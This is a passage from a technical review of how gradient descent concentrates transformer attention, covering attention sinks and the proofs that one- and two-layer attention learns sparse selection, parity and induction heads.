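Later in training the bound is much too weak. It guarantees a ratio of 0.01 only once the accumulated gradient reaches 9,900, but the example reaches that ratio at about 33. Attention still approaches one-hot slowly. Raising the winning weight from 0.90 to 0.99 takes ten thousand times as long as everything before it, which is consistent with a lemma by Varre and colleagues that the losing weights shrink like 1/log² t.

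In this example, most of the drop in loss happens before attention becomes much more concentrated. The attention pattern is still almost uniform if training stops at a loss of 0.2, but if training continues to 0.001, the head seems to have selected one position.

### Squared loss and sigmoid attention

The weights become one-hot only if the accumulated gradient grows without limit. Under the logistic loss it does, because a larger ū always lowers the loss further. Under a squared loss, ½‖b − c‖², the output can match the target exactly. Varre and colleagues analyse this case with value vectors that start at zero and logits that start slightly unequal. The same two equations then hold with g = 1 − ū, which shrinks to zero exponentially, so the accumulated gradient stays finite and the weights generally do not become one-hot.

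The effect can be very small. If one of ten logits starts 0.1 above the other nine, training widens its lead to only about 0.16, and its position ends with an attention weight of 0.12. The feedback has more time to act when training converges more slowly. In simulations, Varre and colleagues made the regression problem harder by making some output directions affect the error much less than others, and the attention weights became more concentrated.

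Softmax matters because it makes positions compete. The term uᵢ − ū compares each position with the average, so some logits must fall while others rise. Sigmoid attention computes each weight separately as 1/(1 + exp(−sᵢ)), so the weights need not sum to 1. The logit's rate of change is g aᵢ(1 − aᵢ)uᵢ, which contains no average, so every position with positive usefulness gains weight, however useful the others are. Varre and colleagues found no comparable concentration in their simulations with sigmoid weights, but they do not prove that it cannot occur.

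Normalisation alone is not enough either. Varre and colleagues also considered weights of the form f(sᵢ)/Σⱼ f(sⱼ) for other increasing functions f. The positions keep their order, but how far the weights concentrate depends on f. In simulations with the logistic loss, f(x) = x² could lead to one-hot weights, but f(x) = x did not.

### The relative speed of logits and values

In the equations above, logits and value vectors learn at the same rate. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2026) varies the ratio of these two rates in a one-layer model that predicts the next token. Some tokens in this model are relevant, unlike in the value-softmax model. Each class of sequences has its own "distinct" tokens, which reveal the answer, and all classes share "common" tokens, which do not.

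Vashisht and Ramaswamy assume that the distinct tokens are orthogonal to one another and to the common tokens, and that all weights start at zero. Two numbers then describe all of training: the strength of the key-query matrix and the strength of the output matrix, which turns attended tokens into a prediction. Until attention saturates, the output strength grows like log t and the key-query strength like r log² t, where r is the key-query learning rate divided by the output learning rate. In simulations, the loss went to zero for every r. At r = 100 nearly all the attention weight was on the relevant tokens, while at r = 0.01 attention was still close to uniform. The growth rates imply that a low r only delays the concentration of attention, but training in practice stops long before the limit.

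Training the value and output matrices separately, as real transformers do, also matters because it makes their product learn faster as it grows. In a small experiment with separate matrices, the loss fell almost to zero while the distinct tokens still had little attention weight, so there was little left to gain from attending to them more. A model that trained the product directly learned more slowly and kept sharpening its attention.

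On real text, Vashisht and Ramaswamy multiplied only the key-query learning rate, by a factor between 20 and 100. They used three datasets in which annotations mark the relevant words, and measured the share of inputs where those words received a large part of the attention:

| Task | Normal learning rate | Faster key-query learning | Change in test performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions (SQuAD) | 13% | 43% | +0.8 points |
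| Subject–verb agreement | 42% | 77% | +1.0 points |
| Detecting hate speech (HateXplain) | 0% | 44% | +1.2 points |

The models in each row perform about equally well, so a training setting that hardly affects the predictions partly determines whether attention appears to have found the relevant words.

### A classifier that relies on one token

Varre and colleagues also looked for concentrated attention in small transformers on a task that does not require it. They divided the vocabulary into four groups, one for each label, and drew all of a sequence's tokens from one group. Any single token reveals the label, so the model can classify perfectly however a head distributes its attention over the tokens.

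To test whether a trained model relied on a single token, the researchers swapped the tokens with the highest attention logits between two sequences with different labels. The other tokens in each sequence still indicated the original label. In one-layer models with a single softmax head, the swap could easily reverse the prediction. The effect gradually disappeared in models with more heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

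This is good evidence that concentration can come from training rather than from the task. The concentration also has a drawback, because a head that averaged all the tokens would have been equally accurate on normal inputs and much harder to mislead by changing one token.

### Attention sinks

In large language models, the most common form of concentrated attention is the attention sink, a position (often the first) that receives most of a head's weight regardless of the input. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) studied three language models of about one billion parameters and classified between 52% and 81% of their heads as attending to the beginning-of-sequence token.

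According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a widely discussed explanation for attention sinks is that softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no position is relevant. Varre and colleagues object that this does not explain why the weight goes to a single position, since a head could also add a constant to its output by attending to a whole set of positions.

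They propose that the feedback between values and logits determines which solution training reaches. Suppose many queries have their own attention logits but share the same value vectors and need the same output b. Each query's attention weights then converge to the position that was most useful at the start of training. This position is the same for all the queries because they share the value vectors, so it becomes a sink.

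The argument does not explain why sinks usually form at the first position. Varre and colleagues call the winner "token 0" only because they number the positions by initial usefulness. A causal mask could favour the first position, since it is the only one that every query can attend to, but their model has no mask.

The feedback may also help explain massive activations, which are extremely large entries in the internal vectors of a few tokens. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, the first token's vector suddenly becomes much longer at around layer 2, where attention to it also jumps. Varre and colleagues simulated a variant of their model in which the same vectors determine both the logits and the values. In that simulation, too, one position received nearly all the attention and its vector grew without bound.

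Varre and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers on a task that produces sinks. Each sequence has a beginning marker, several random tokens and a final token that matches one of the earlier ones. The model has to predict the token that followed the earlier match, which it can do with an induction head, a head that attends to that token. At the random positions there is nothing to retrieve. They counted a second-layer head as a sink head if it gave the marker more than 90% of its attention weight on average at those positions.

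Attention functions with positive, normalised weights consistently produced more sink heads than those without normalisation or those that allowed negative weights. But almost no sinks formed under any attention function unless the loss counted the predictions at the random positions as well as the final prediction.

### A task that cannot be solved without a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that a sink can also be necessary, using a task modelled on heads that other researchers had found in language models. One head in Gemma 7B becomes active at an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning marker. Another, in Llama 2-7B, attends to varied positions in code but almost only to the first position in ordinary text.

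In Ran-Milo's task, a sequence has a beginning marker without content, ordinary tokens with random content, and one trigger token. The model must output the average of all tokens so far except the marker at the trigger, and zero at every other position. The main theorem covers all models with one softmax attention layer. For any tolerance ε and any probability below 1, a model whose worst-case error is small enough will, with at least that probability, put at least 1 − ε of its attention weight on the marker at every non-trigger position.

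The proof rules out the alternatives one by one:

- The first position can attend only to itself and must output zero, so the marker's value vector must be almost zero.
- If the second position is an ordinary token, it can attend only to the marker and itself. Its own value vector, multiplied by its weight, must then be almost zero too.
- Longer sequences give the same result for every ordinary token that a non-trigger position attends to, so the model cannot rely on large contributions that cancel out.
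- An ordinary token that receives substantial weight must therefore have a value vector close to zero. But then its content is lost when the trigger needs it for the average.

The weight has to go to the marker, the only token the model can map to zero without losing anything.

The guarantee is much weaker with several layers, where it ensures only that at least one layer has a sink at one or more non-trigger positions. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, Ran-Milo found one head that put almost no weight on the marker, while others had strong sinks.

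The task does not require a sink when attention is not normalised. Ran-Milo constructs a head with ReLU attention, which sets negative logits to zero and does not force the weights to sum to 1. This head solves the task exactly with zero weight on the marker, because it can output zero by giving every token zero weight. Trained ReLU models did not develop sinks either.

### Where the two explanations conflict

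Ran-Milo concludes that sinks on such tasks are "a structural necessity" rather than a by-product of optimisation, while Varre and colleagues trace sinks to the optimisation dynamics of softmax. These theorems are compatible because they concern different tasks. In the value-softmax model, uniform attention can reach zero loss, and only the training method favours a one-hot pattern. On the trigger task, every sufficiently accurate softmax model has a sink, regardless of how its parameters were found.

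They do conflict over the evidence from models without softmax. Ran-Milo takes the absence of sinks in ReLU models as a sign that normalisation, rather than the training dynamics, causes them. But in the equations of Varre and colleagues, positions compete because of normalisation, so both explanations predict that sinks disappear without it.

The same problem affects the largest comparison available. Varre and colleagues ran two published 7-billion-parameter language models, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention, on 1,000 text samples. The models were matched in hyperparameters and computing power. They measured the share of each head's total attention that went to the position with the highest logit, and it was much higher in the softmax heads. This confirms that normalisation matters in real language models. But a sigmoid head is free of both pressures, so the comparison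 cannot show whether the softmax heads concentrated their attention because the weight had to go somewhere or because training concentrated it without need.

The small induction models do not settle the question either. When the loss ignored the random positions, training did not require the heads to keep their output constant there, but it also provided no gradient at those positions to concentrate the weights.

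Other experiments distinguish the two explanations better. Ran-Milo trained with a squared-error loss, for which the value-softmax model predicts only partial concentration, but the softmax heads still put nearly all their weight on the marker. This result fits the necessity explanation better, although the value-softmax model is too simple to give a firm prediction for the trigger task. The classifier that relied on one token favors the value-softmax explanation, because its task never requires a head to output zero or ignore its input.

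Both explanations can also apply to the same head. Ran-Milo's task contains only one token without content. If there were two, a head could output zero by dividing its weight between them in any proportion. The need for a zero output would still keep attention away from the ordinary tokens, but training would determine whether the weight ended up on one of the tokens without content or on both.

A sink's value vector also helps show what the sink does. The sink in Ran-Milo's proof has a value close to zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the output. The sink that Varre and colleagues describe has a large value and gives every position the same output. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found both kinds in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer. One group of sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. The other group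 had value vectors of normal length and added roughly the same vector at every position.

Interventions on pretrained vision transformers supported this division. Setting a sink's value to zero hardly changed the model's final representations in the first group but changed them substantially in the second. Replacing a value in the second group with one from a different image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary value, so these sinks contribute largely the same thing for every image.

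Fesser and colleagues also trained vision transformers with a gate that lets a head scale its output down to zero. The average number of near-zero sinks per image fell from 0.25 to 0.00, as expected if those sinks served to produce a zero output. The number of sinks that add a shared vector rose from 0.09 to 3.80. A need to output nothing therefore cannot explain all sinks, but these experiments do not show that the feedback between values and logits caused the rest.

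Sinks may have still more causes. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), by Ran-Milo and two colleagues, identifies several components that together produce the sink in GPT-2. Each component is missing from some other model that still has sinks. Neither explanation predicts where in a network sinks appear. In the three models that *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* followed through training, sinks formed first in higher layers and never in the lowest two. In one of these models, the third layer acquired a sink only about halfway through training, more than 100 times later than the middle layers.

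## One attention layer on tasks with known relevant positions

In the value-softmax model, attention concentrated even though no position mattered more than another. To prove that training recovers a selection rule, theorists therefore define random data in which a known set of positions determines the answer, then show that training moves the attention weight to that set.

Most of these proofs rely on symmetry. If the data are symmetric across positions and the weights start at zero, gradient descent can move the matrices in only a few directions. A key-query matrix with thousands of entries then reduces to one or two numbers, and the proof tracks how those numbers change during training.

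### Sparse token selection

In *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on a task that Sanford and colleagues had devised to compare what different architectures can express. The input consists of T tokens, each a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and a query that specifies q of the T positions. The model has to output the average of the tokens at those positions. The positions are chosen at random for each input, so the model cannot memorise them.

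Each token vector is joined to the encoding eᵢ of its position. In the simpler version of the task, eᵢ has a 1 in coordinate i and 0 everywhere else. The query consists only of e(S), the sum of the encodings of the positions it names. The dot product e(S) · eᵢ is therefore 1 if the query names position i and 0 otherwise.

Training adjusts the key-query matrix W and the value matrix V together, both from zero, to reduce the expected squared error over all possible inputs. W also has entries through which the content of the tokens could affect the logits. But the content carries no information about which positions the query names, so the gradient on those entries averages out to zero. Because every position is equally likely to be named, the diagonal entries that compare positions all receive the same gradient, and so do the off-diagonal ones. Wang and colleagues prove that throughout training:

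- the position part of W equals C(I − J/T), where I is the identity matrix, J is a matrix of ones and C is a single number, while the rest of W stays at zero;
- V passes on the token content multiplied by a single number α, and ignores the position encodings.

The logit of position i is then C(e(S) · eᵢ − q/T). The second term is the same for every position, so softmax ignores it. Named positions effectively have a logit of C and all others 0, which gives each named position the attention weight

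1 / (q + (T − q)e⁻ᶜ).

With 20 positions, 3 of them named, and C = 5, the 17 other positions contribute 17e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.115 to the denominator. Each named position gets 1/3.115 ≈ 0.32, close to the ideal third, and the others together get 0.115/3.115 ≈ 0.04. The table gives the weights for other values of C and the α that minimises the loss for each.

| C | Weight of each named position | Weight of the other 17 together | Best α |
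|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.333 | 0.0003 | 1.00 |

As C grows, the best α rises and then falls. At C = 2, each named token has a weight of 0.19 instead of 0.33, and a larger α partly makes up for this. But if α is too large, the gradient on C changes sign and attention starts to spread out again. In the example, C grows at C = 2 as long as α is below 2.04. At C = 5 the limit is 1.045, just above the best α of 1.038. Much of the proof shows that α never exceeds this limit as it follows its changing best value. C therefore keeps growing, and attention converges to an even split over the named positions.

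C grows quickly until the named positions hold a sizeable share of the weight, then slows down. The theorem guarantees a loss below ε after a number of steps proportional to T²d/ε, up to logarithmic factors. The loss shrinks with the square of the weight on the wrong positions, so at this rate that weight falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps. Raising C from 5 to 10 would then take about 20,000 times as long as reaching 5.

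### Random encodings and longer sequences

If each position has its own coordinate, the encodings need T coordinates, and W has no trained entry for position T + 1. Wang and colleagues' main theorem therefore uses random encodings, whose entries are all plus or minus the same small number. The number of coordinates only needs to grow in proportion to q log T. Any two encodings have a dot product of at most δ in absolute value, where δ must be below 0.1. The query's encoding is constructed so that its dot product with each named position's encoding is exactly 1. Its dot product with every other encoding is at most δ/(1 − 2δ), which is less than 0.125.

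The model also receives new random encodings at every training step, a technique Wang and colleagues took from Shen and colleagues. Because the encoding of position 7 keeps changing, W can only learn to compare whatever encodings it receives, not anything specific to position 7. The position part of W converges in direction to the identity matrix.

The same matrix works on longer sequences because the extra positions do not match the query. If we keep C = 5 and the exact 0-or-1 matches of the example but increase the length from 20 to 40, each named position still gets 0.31, while the combined share of the other positions rises from 0.04 to 0.08. If the loss at the training length T₁ is at most ε, the loss at a greater length T₂ is at most of order (T₂/T₁)²ε. This bound holds up to a maximum length set by the number of coordinates in the encodings.

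Wang and colleagues trained an attention layer on sequences of 200 tokens with three named positions and tested it on lengths from 250 to 400. With random position encodings, the error on the longer sequences approached zero after about 10,000 steps. With fixed encodings, it never fell below a certain level. Performance on longer sequences therefore depended on how the researchers encoded positions during training as well as on the attention layer.

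### What fully connected networks cannot do

In a fully connected network, every neuron in the first layer receives the whole input. Wang and colleagues prove that any such network with fewer than Td neurons in its first layer has an expected squared error of at least (T − q)/(Tq(T − 1)) on this task, regardless of its depth or training. A first layer this small maps some different inputs to the same values, but the correct answer depends on every coordinate of every token. The transformer needs a width of only about d + q log T.

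The lower bound on the error is small, though. For 200 tokens of dimension 5 and three named positions, it is 0.0016, while a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1.67. The theorem therefore rules out an exact solution by a narrow fully connected network, but not a close approximation.

### Single-location regression

In single-location regression, the relevant position can be identified only from the token there, whereas in sparse token selection the query specifies the relevant positions. Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024), in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*, draw T Gaussian tokens in d dimensions and pick one position at random. The token at that position has mean √(d/2)k*, where k* is a fixed unknown unit vector, and all the others have mean zero. The target is the dot product of the relevant token with a second unknown direction v*, orthogonal to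 k*, plus noise. They compare the task to judging the sentiment of a text when it depends on a single word whose position varies.

A head must select the token that points along k* and then measure it along v*. Choosing the longest token does not help when the variance of the relevant token is set to ½, because all tokens then have the same average squared length. A linear model fails because it gives each position a fixed coefficient. If the relevant position is equally likely to be any of ten, the best linear model explains only about 5% of the target's variance, and this share goes to zero as sequences get longer.

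The predictor that Marion and colleagues analyse is

f(X) = Σₜ erf(λ k · xₜ)(v · xₜ),

where k and v are the trained vectors and λ is a number that the researchers set. The error function erf, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, replaces softmax. Marion and colleagues chose it because it makes the expected loss computable by formula. The resulting factors are not attention weights in the usual sense. They can be negative, they need not sum to 1, and each depends on one token only.

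For example, let d = 400, T = 10 and λ = 0.1, and suppose that k and v already equal k* and v*. The relevant token gets a factor of about erf(1.41) = 0.95. The other nine get factors of random sign, typically about 0.11 in size. Together, these nine contribute an expected squared error of 0.11, excluding noise, compared with 0.5 for always predicting zero. The error vanishes only in a limit where d is much larger than 1/λ² and 1/λ² is much larger than T.

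Marion and colleagues rescale k and v to length 1 after every step, so training changes their directions but cannot sharpen the selection by making k longer. They prove that with a fixed λ and small enough steps, (k, v) converges to (k*, v*) or (−k*, −v*). Both limits compute the same function because the sign changes cancel. Training therefore recovers the rule for a single head, but λ alone determines how cleanly the head separates the relevant token from the others.

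The proof requires k · v* = 0, v · k* = 0 and k · v = 0 at the start, and covers almost every starting point that satisfies these conditions. Gradient descent preserves the three equalities, so the proof only has to track k · k* and v · v*. In practice, choosing such a starting point requires already knowing k* and v*. Random vectors in high dimensions come close, with dot products of around 0.05 for d = 400, but the theorem requires exact zeros. In experiments from random starting points, training recovered both directions when λ decreased over time, but not consistently when λ was fixed, as it is in the theorem. Marion and colleagues say a natural extension would be to study tasks with several relevant tokens, which relate to multi-head attention.

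### Patches that belong together

The relevant positions can also form groups. Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022), in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, divide the patches of an artificial image into groups of equal size. Every patch in one randomly chosen group contains the same feature with the sign of the label. Patches in the other groups occasionally contain the feature with a random sign. Because these misleading patches outnumber the informative ones, any model that applies a function to a weighted sum of all patches is wrong at least one time in eight. Averaging within each group makes the group with consistent signs stand out.

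In the model Jelassi and colleagues study, the attention logits do not depend on the image. Training adjusts one logit for each pair of different positions and a value vector that all patches share. They prove that each patch ends up with its highest logits on exactly the patches in its own group, which they call patch association, and that the model classifies almost all new images correctly. The theorem establishes this ranking of the logits, but not that the attention weight outside the group vanishes.

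The value vector first aligns with the feature, but uniform attention cannot separate the informative group from the noise. The logits within groups then grow faster than those between groups, after which the value vector can grow further and reduce the loss. The theorem for finite training data starts from small random values. Wang and colleagues' objection that the proof needs a start close to the solution is true of the idealised version, in which the value vector already points along the feature.

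A model can solve the task without learning the groups. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a transformer that classifies just as reliably, even though the position encodings most similar to each patch's own all belong to patches in other groups. They also trained a vision transformer on patches of Gaussian noise, labeled by a small convolutional network that processed the patches in groups. The model reached a low test error, but the similarities between its position encodings looked random. Whether training recovers the groups therefore depends on the images as well as the labeling rule.

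### Two bits whose product determines the label

*Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) uses sequences of n random bits, each 1 or −1. The label is minus the product of the bits at two unknown positions, i and j, which are the same for every input. Neither bit alone gives any information about the label.

Their model has two heads, each of which computes a weighted average of the bits, and it outputs minus the product of the two averages. The logits depend only on fixed random position encodings, and training adjusts just one query vector per head. Attention is nearly uniform at first. Of all the pairs of bits in the product, only the pair from i and j correlates with the label, so the gradient pushes both heads' attention towards i and j. To prevent both heads from concentrating on the same position, Han and Ghoshdastidar start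 one query as the exact opposite of the other. If the first head gives slightly more weight to i than to j, the second does the reverse.

One very large gradient step amplifies these small differences. With high probability, each head then puts nearly all its weight on a different relevant position, and the error on every input goes to zero as n grows. The theorem requires a step size of at least m^(3/2)n², where m is the length of the encodings. For n = 30 bits and m = 20, the values in Han and Ghoshdastidar's experiment, this minimum is about 80,000.

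The theorem requires m to be at least (log n)⁴, so the number of trained parameters grows much more slowly than the sequence length n, whereas fully connected networks need at least on the order of n parameters. With natural logarithms, however, (log n)⁴ is less than n only for sequences longer than about 5,500 bits. This parameter count also excludes the fixed encodings, one per position. In the experiments, much shorter encodings than the theorem requires were enough.

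Han and Ghoshdastidar also compared softmax with linear attention and erf attention over 50 runs each. At the large step size, the softmax heads found their positions within a few passes through the data in almost all runs. With linear attention, the loss fluctuated around 0.5, and only about half the runs eventually converged. With erf attention, the loss stayed near 0.9 in most runs. The large step size favours softmax because it comes from the softmax theorem, but the alternatives still failed in more than half the runs at a step size of 2.

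These results also matter for single-location regression, where the proof depends on replacing softmax with erf. Han and Ghoshdastidar cite a 2025 result by Duranthon and colleagues that, on this task, softmax attention can reach vanishing error in a high-dimensional limit, while attention that weights each token separately cannot. Marion and colleagues' erf predictor also weights each token separately, but its error vanishes when d is much larger than T, so the two results presumably concern different limits.

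### Parity with intermediate steps

*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extends the problem from two secret positions to k. The label is now the parity of the bits at those positions, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. In one version of the task, the training sequences contain only the input and the answer. In the other, they also contain the running parity after each secret bit. For example, if the input is 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4, the running parities are 1, 0, 1, and the last one is the answer.

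Each step depends on just two tokens, the previous running parity and one secret bit. The one-layer model starts with uniform attention, and training adjusts the key-query matrix and the first layer of the feed-forward network that follows it. The token embeddings and the output weights stay fixed. The proof has three phases:

- Given the current running parity, only one input bit correlates with the next step, so the feed-forward network becomes sensitive to that bit.
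- This sensitivity produces a gradient that increases the attention weight on the bit's position until attention is almost one-hot.
- The feed-forward network learns how to combine the selected bit with the running parity.

After training, every attention weight is within 1/n⁸ of its one-hot value for an input of n bits, and the model computes every step correctly. The proof covers training on a finite number of examples, roughly proportional to n, unlike most of the other proofs. The theorem applies only if k lies in a narrow range that grows slightly more slowly than n. For a million bits, the range ends at 27.

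Without the intermediate steps, no single input bit correlates with the answer when k is greater than 1, so the first phase has nothing to detect. Wen and colleagues prove that a model of limited size that makes only a constant number of passes through the data needs a number of examples exponential in k, even though it could represent the solution. More passes help. With 20 bits and 6 secret positions, most of the transformers they tested learned the task without intermediate steps from 10,000 examples, given up to 1,000 passes. With the steps, 5 passes were enough.

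The predicted pattern also appeared in a standard one-layer, one-head transformer trained with intermediate steps on 40-bit inputs with 20 secret positions. On an example input, each step attended mainly to the secret position it needed.

### Recovering a teacher's attention pattern

One theorem in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers several such tasks. A "teacher" model generates the target for each output position by averaging K input vectors, multiplying the average by a matrix V* and, optionally, applying a simple nonlinear function. The K vectors come from the same positions in every input. Convolution with average pooling and a version of sparse token selection with fixed relevant positions both have this form. No query specifies the relevant positions, so the student, the attention layer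 being trained, must store them in its weights.

The student is an attention layer whose logits depend only on orthogonal position encodings. Gradient descent on Gaussian inputs trains its key-query and value matrices, starting from zero. As in Wang and colleagues' proof, a few numbers are enough to describe the matrices. Zhang and colleagues prove that the student's attention weights converge to the teacher's averaging weights and its value matrix converges to V*. They also prove matching upper and lower bounds showing that the excess loss after t steps is proportional to 1/t, up to constant factors. The number of steps needed to reach a given loss grows with the fourth power of the number of positions.

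In a test on real images, Zhang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on the handwritten digits of MNIST and used its first layer as the teacher. The student's attention matched the teacher's pooling pattern except at patches along the edge of the image. Those patches are almost always blank, so their attention weights hardly affect the output and training does little to correct them. This problem doesn't arise with Gaussian inputs, because no position is consistently blank.

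### What was left for training to find

The six results differ in how much the researchers settled before training began:

| Study | Rule after training | Kind of rule | What the logits could depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Attend to the positions the query names | Positional | Positions and content |
| Marion and colleagues | Attend to the token that points along k* | Content | Content only |
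| Jelassi and colleagues | Attend to patches in the same group | Positional | Positions only |
| Han and Ghoshdastidar | Each head attends to one fixed position | Positional | Positions only |
| Wen and colleagues | At each step, attend to that step's secret position | Positional | Positions and content |
| Zhang and colleagues | Attend to the positions the teacher averages | Positional | Positions only |

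In four of the six models, the architecture alone determined whether the rule would select by position or by content. Training still had to find the particular positions, groups or direction. Han and Ghoshdastidar also built in the right number of heads, the multiplication of the heads' outputs and the opposite starting points.

Wang and colleagues left the model free to use content, but training made no use of it. They encoded the query so that comparing it with each position's encoding identifies the named positions. Training only had to discover that comparison and make it sharper. Wen and colleagues built less into the encoding. They gave every combination of a position and a bit value its own random embedding, so nothing in the encoding links a step to its secret position, and the model has to learn the link for both values of the bit. Their training data helped by including the result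 of every step.

Two experiments tested whether excluding content from the logits matters. When Zhang and colleagues trained a layer without this restriction on their teacher's data, the matrix entries that let content affect the logits hardly changed. Jelassi and colleagues compared small vision transformers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The version with position-only attention classified 68.9% of test images correctly, compared with 71.9% for the standard version.

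## Two attention layers and the recovery of hidden dependence between positions

In the one-layer models above, a head could recognise a relevant position from that position's own token or encoding. An induction head has to find what followed earlier occurrences of the current token, so an earlier attention layer must copy into each position the token before it. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves that gradient descent can train two such layers on a task where a hidden graph determines which earlier position each token depends on.

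### Random sequences with causal structure

Every position in the graph has at most one parent, an earlier position whose token influences its own. A position without a parent is a root. The graph is the same for all sequences, but each sequence has its own transition matrix π, where π(s′|s) is the probability that a position holds token s′ if its parent holds token s. With S possible tokens and sequences of length T, Nichani and colleagues generate each example in three steps:

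- Draw π from a fixed distribution over transition matrices, the prior.
- Fill positions 1 to T − 1 from left to right. Draw each root's token from μ, the long-run token frequencies under π, and every other token from π, given its parent's token.
- Draw the last token uniformly at random. The target is a successor drawn from π, given this last token.

Because π changes from sequence to sequence, the model has to estimate it from each sequence. It can do this by counting which tokens occur at positions whose parent holds the same token as the last position. To count them, the model needs to know the graph, which training can store in the weights because the graph is the same for every sequence.

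The simplest graph is a chain, in which each position's parent is the one before it. In another, each even position depends on the odd position before it, as in a prompt that alternates inputs to an unknown function with their outputs.

### The disentangled transformer

In an ordinary transformer, each position carries one vector, the residual stream, through all the layers, and every head adds its output to that vector. These outputs can overlap, making them hard to tell apart. Nichani and colleagues therefore study a "disentangled" transformer, based on a model by Friedman and colleagues, in which every head appends its output to the vector instead of adding it. The vector starts with one coordinate for each possible token and one for each position. With one head per layer, its length doubles at every layer, so for S = 10 possible tokens and T = 20 positions it grows from 30 to 60 and then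 120. Each head also has a single key-query matrix, and the final output matrix absorbs the value matrices.

The two architectures can compute the same functions. For every ordinary transformer made only of attention layers, some disentangled transformer with the same number of layers and heads gives the same outputs. The reverse also holds if the ordinary transformer's vectors are long enough. This equivalence does not extend to training, because training keys and queries separately can favour a different matrix than training their product does, as the max-margin results showed.

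The convergence theorem covers a smaller model, in which only two blocks of the key-query matrices can change:

- Block A has T × T entries and contains the first layer's attention logits, which depend only on positions.
- Block B has S × S entries and determines the second layer's logits, by comparing the last token with the tokens that the first layer copied to each position.

The remaining key-query entries stay at zero, and a fixed output matrix returns the weighted average of the tokens the second layer attends to. With S = 10 and T = 20, training adjusts 310 numbers instead of 5,700. Nichani and colleagues chose these blocks because these were the parts of the key-query matrices that grew when they trained the full model. But this choice determines before training starts that the first layer will select by position and the second by content.

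### The induction head as a special case

On a chain, the ideal first layer attends from each position to the previous one and copies the token there. For the sequence blue, red, green, red, blue, red, it produces:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | blue | red | green | red | blue | red |
| Copied token | blue | blue | red | green | red | mixture |

(Position 1 can attend only to itself. Position 6 is a root, because its token is drawn at random, so it averages all the tokens.)

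The last position holds red, so the second layer attends equally to positions 3 and 5, which carry a copied red. The model then predicts green and blue with probability ½ each, matching how often each followed red in the sequence. This second layer is an induction head that averages over all earlier matches instead of using only the most recent. On any other graph, the same two layers work if the first attends to each position's parent.

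### Why the first layer finds the parents

Training starts with A at zero, so each position attends evenly to itself and all earlier positions. B starts as β₀ times the identity matrix, with β₀ small and positive, so a copied token that matches the last token raises the logit slightly. In the first stage, gradient descent trains only A.

Since β₀ is small, the second layer also attends almost evenly, and the model predicts each token with its overall frequency in the sequence. Suppose that position i now attends a little more to position j. Position i then carries more of j's token, and whenever that token matches the last one, the second layer attends more to i. This moves the prediction towards the token at i. The change lowers the loss if, under π, i's token is more likely to follow j's token than its overall frequency suggests. On average over all sequences, the benefit is

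gᵢⱼ = E[π(sᵢ|sⱼ) / μ(sᵢ)] − 1,

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the tokens at the two positions. For long sequences, each step of gradient descent changes the logit Aᵢⱼ approximately in proportion to

β₀ aᵢⱼ (gᵢⱼ − ḡᵢ),

where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight and ḡᵢ is the average of gᵢⱼ over all j, weighted by attention. The logits in the value-softmax model of Varre and colleagues followed an equation of the same form, but here the usefulness of a position comes from the data and stays nearly constant throughout the first stage.

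If j is the parent of i, the tokens s and s′ occur at j and i with probability μ(s)π(s′|s), so

gᵢⱼ = Σ μ(s)π(s′|s)² / μ(s′) − 1,

where the sum runs over all pairs of tokens and the result is averaged over the prior. This is the chi-squared mutual information between the two tokens. For any two random variables Y and Z, it is defined as

I(Y; Z) = Σ P(y, z)² / (P(y)P(z)) − 1,

which is zero if they are independent and grows with the dependence between them.

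For any other earlier position j, gᵢⱼ is at most the average of two quantities: the mutual information between i and its parent, and the mutual information between i and j. The data processing inequality implies that the second is smaller. According to this inequality, if two variables are related only through a third, they cannot share more information with each other than either shares with the third. In a graph with one parent per position, earlier tokens are related to sᵢ only through the parent's token. The parent therefore has the largest gᵢⱼ. (The attention of position i to itself needs a separate argument, which the binary example below illustrates.)

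The parent's logit becomes the largest in its row at the first step and keeps growing faster than the others, until nearly all of position i's attention weight is on the parent. For every position with a parent, the attention weights therefore approach its row of the graph's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 in the parent's column and 0 elsewhere. A root's token is independent of all earlier tokens, so its gᵢⱼ are zero and its attention stays roughly even, although the proof gives no useful bound for roots near the start of the sequence.

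### A binary chain with flip probability 0.1

Consider a chain with two possible tokens, in which each token differs from the previous one with probability 0.1. Both tokens are equally common. A position and its parent hold each of the two equal pairs with probability 0.45 and each of the two unequal pairs with probability 0.05. Their mutual information is

2 × 0.45²/0.25 + 2 × 0.05²/0.25 − 1 = 0.64.

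A position agrees with its grandparent with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The pairs then have probabilities 0.41 and 0.09, and the mutual information is

2 × 0.41²/0.25 + 2 × 0.09²/0.25 − 1 ≈ 0.41.

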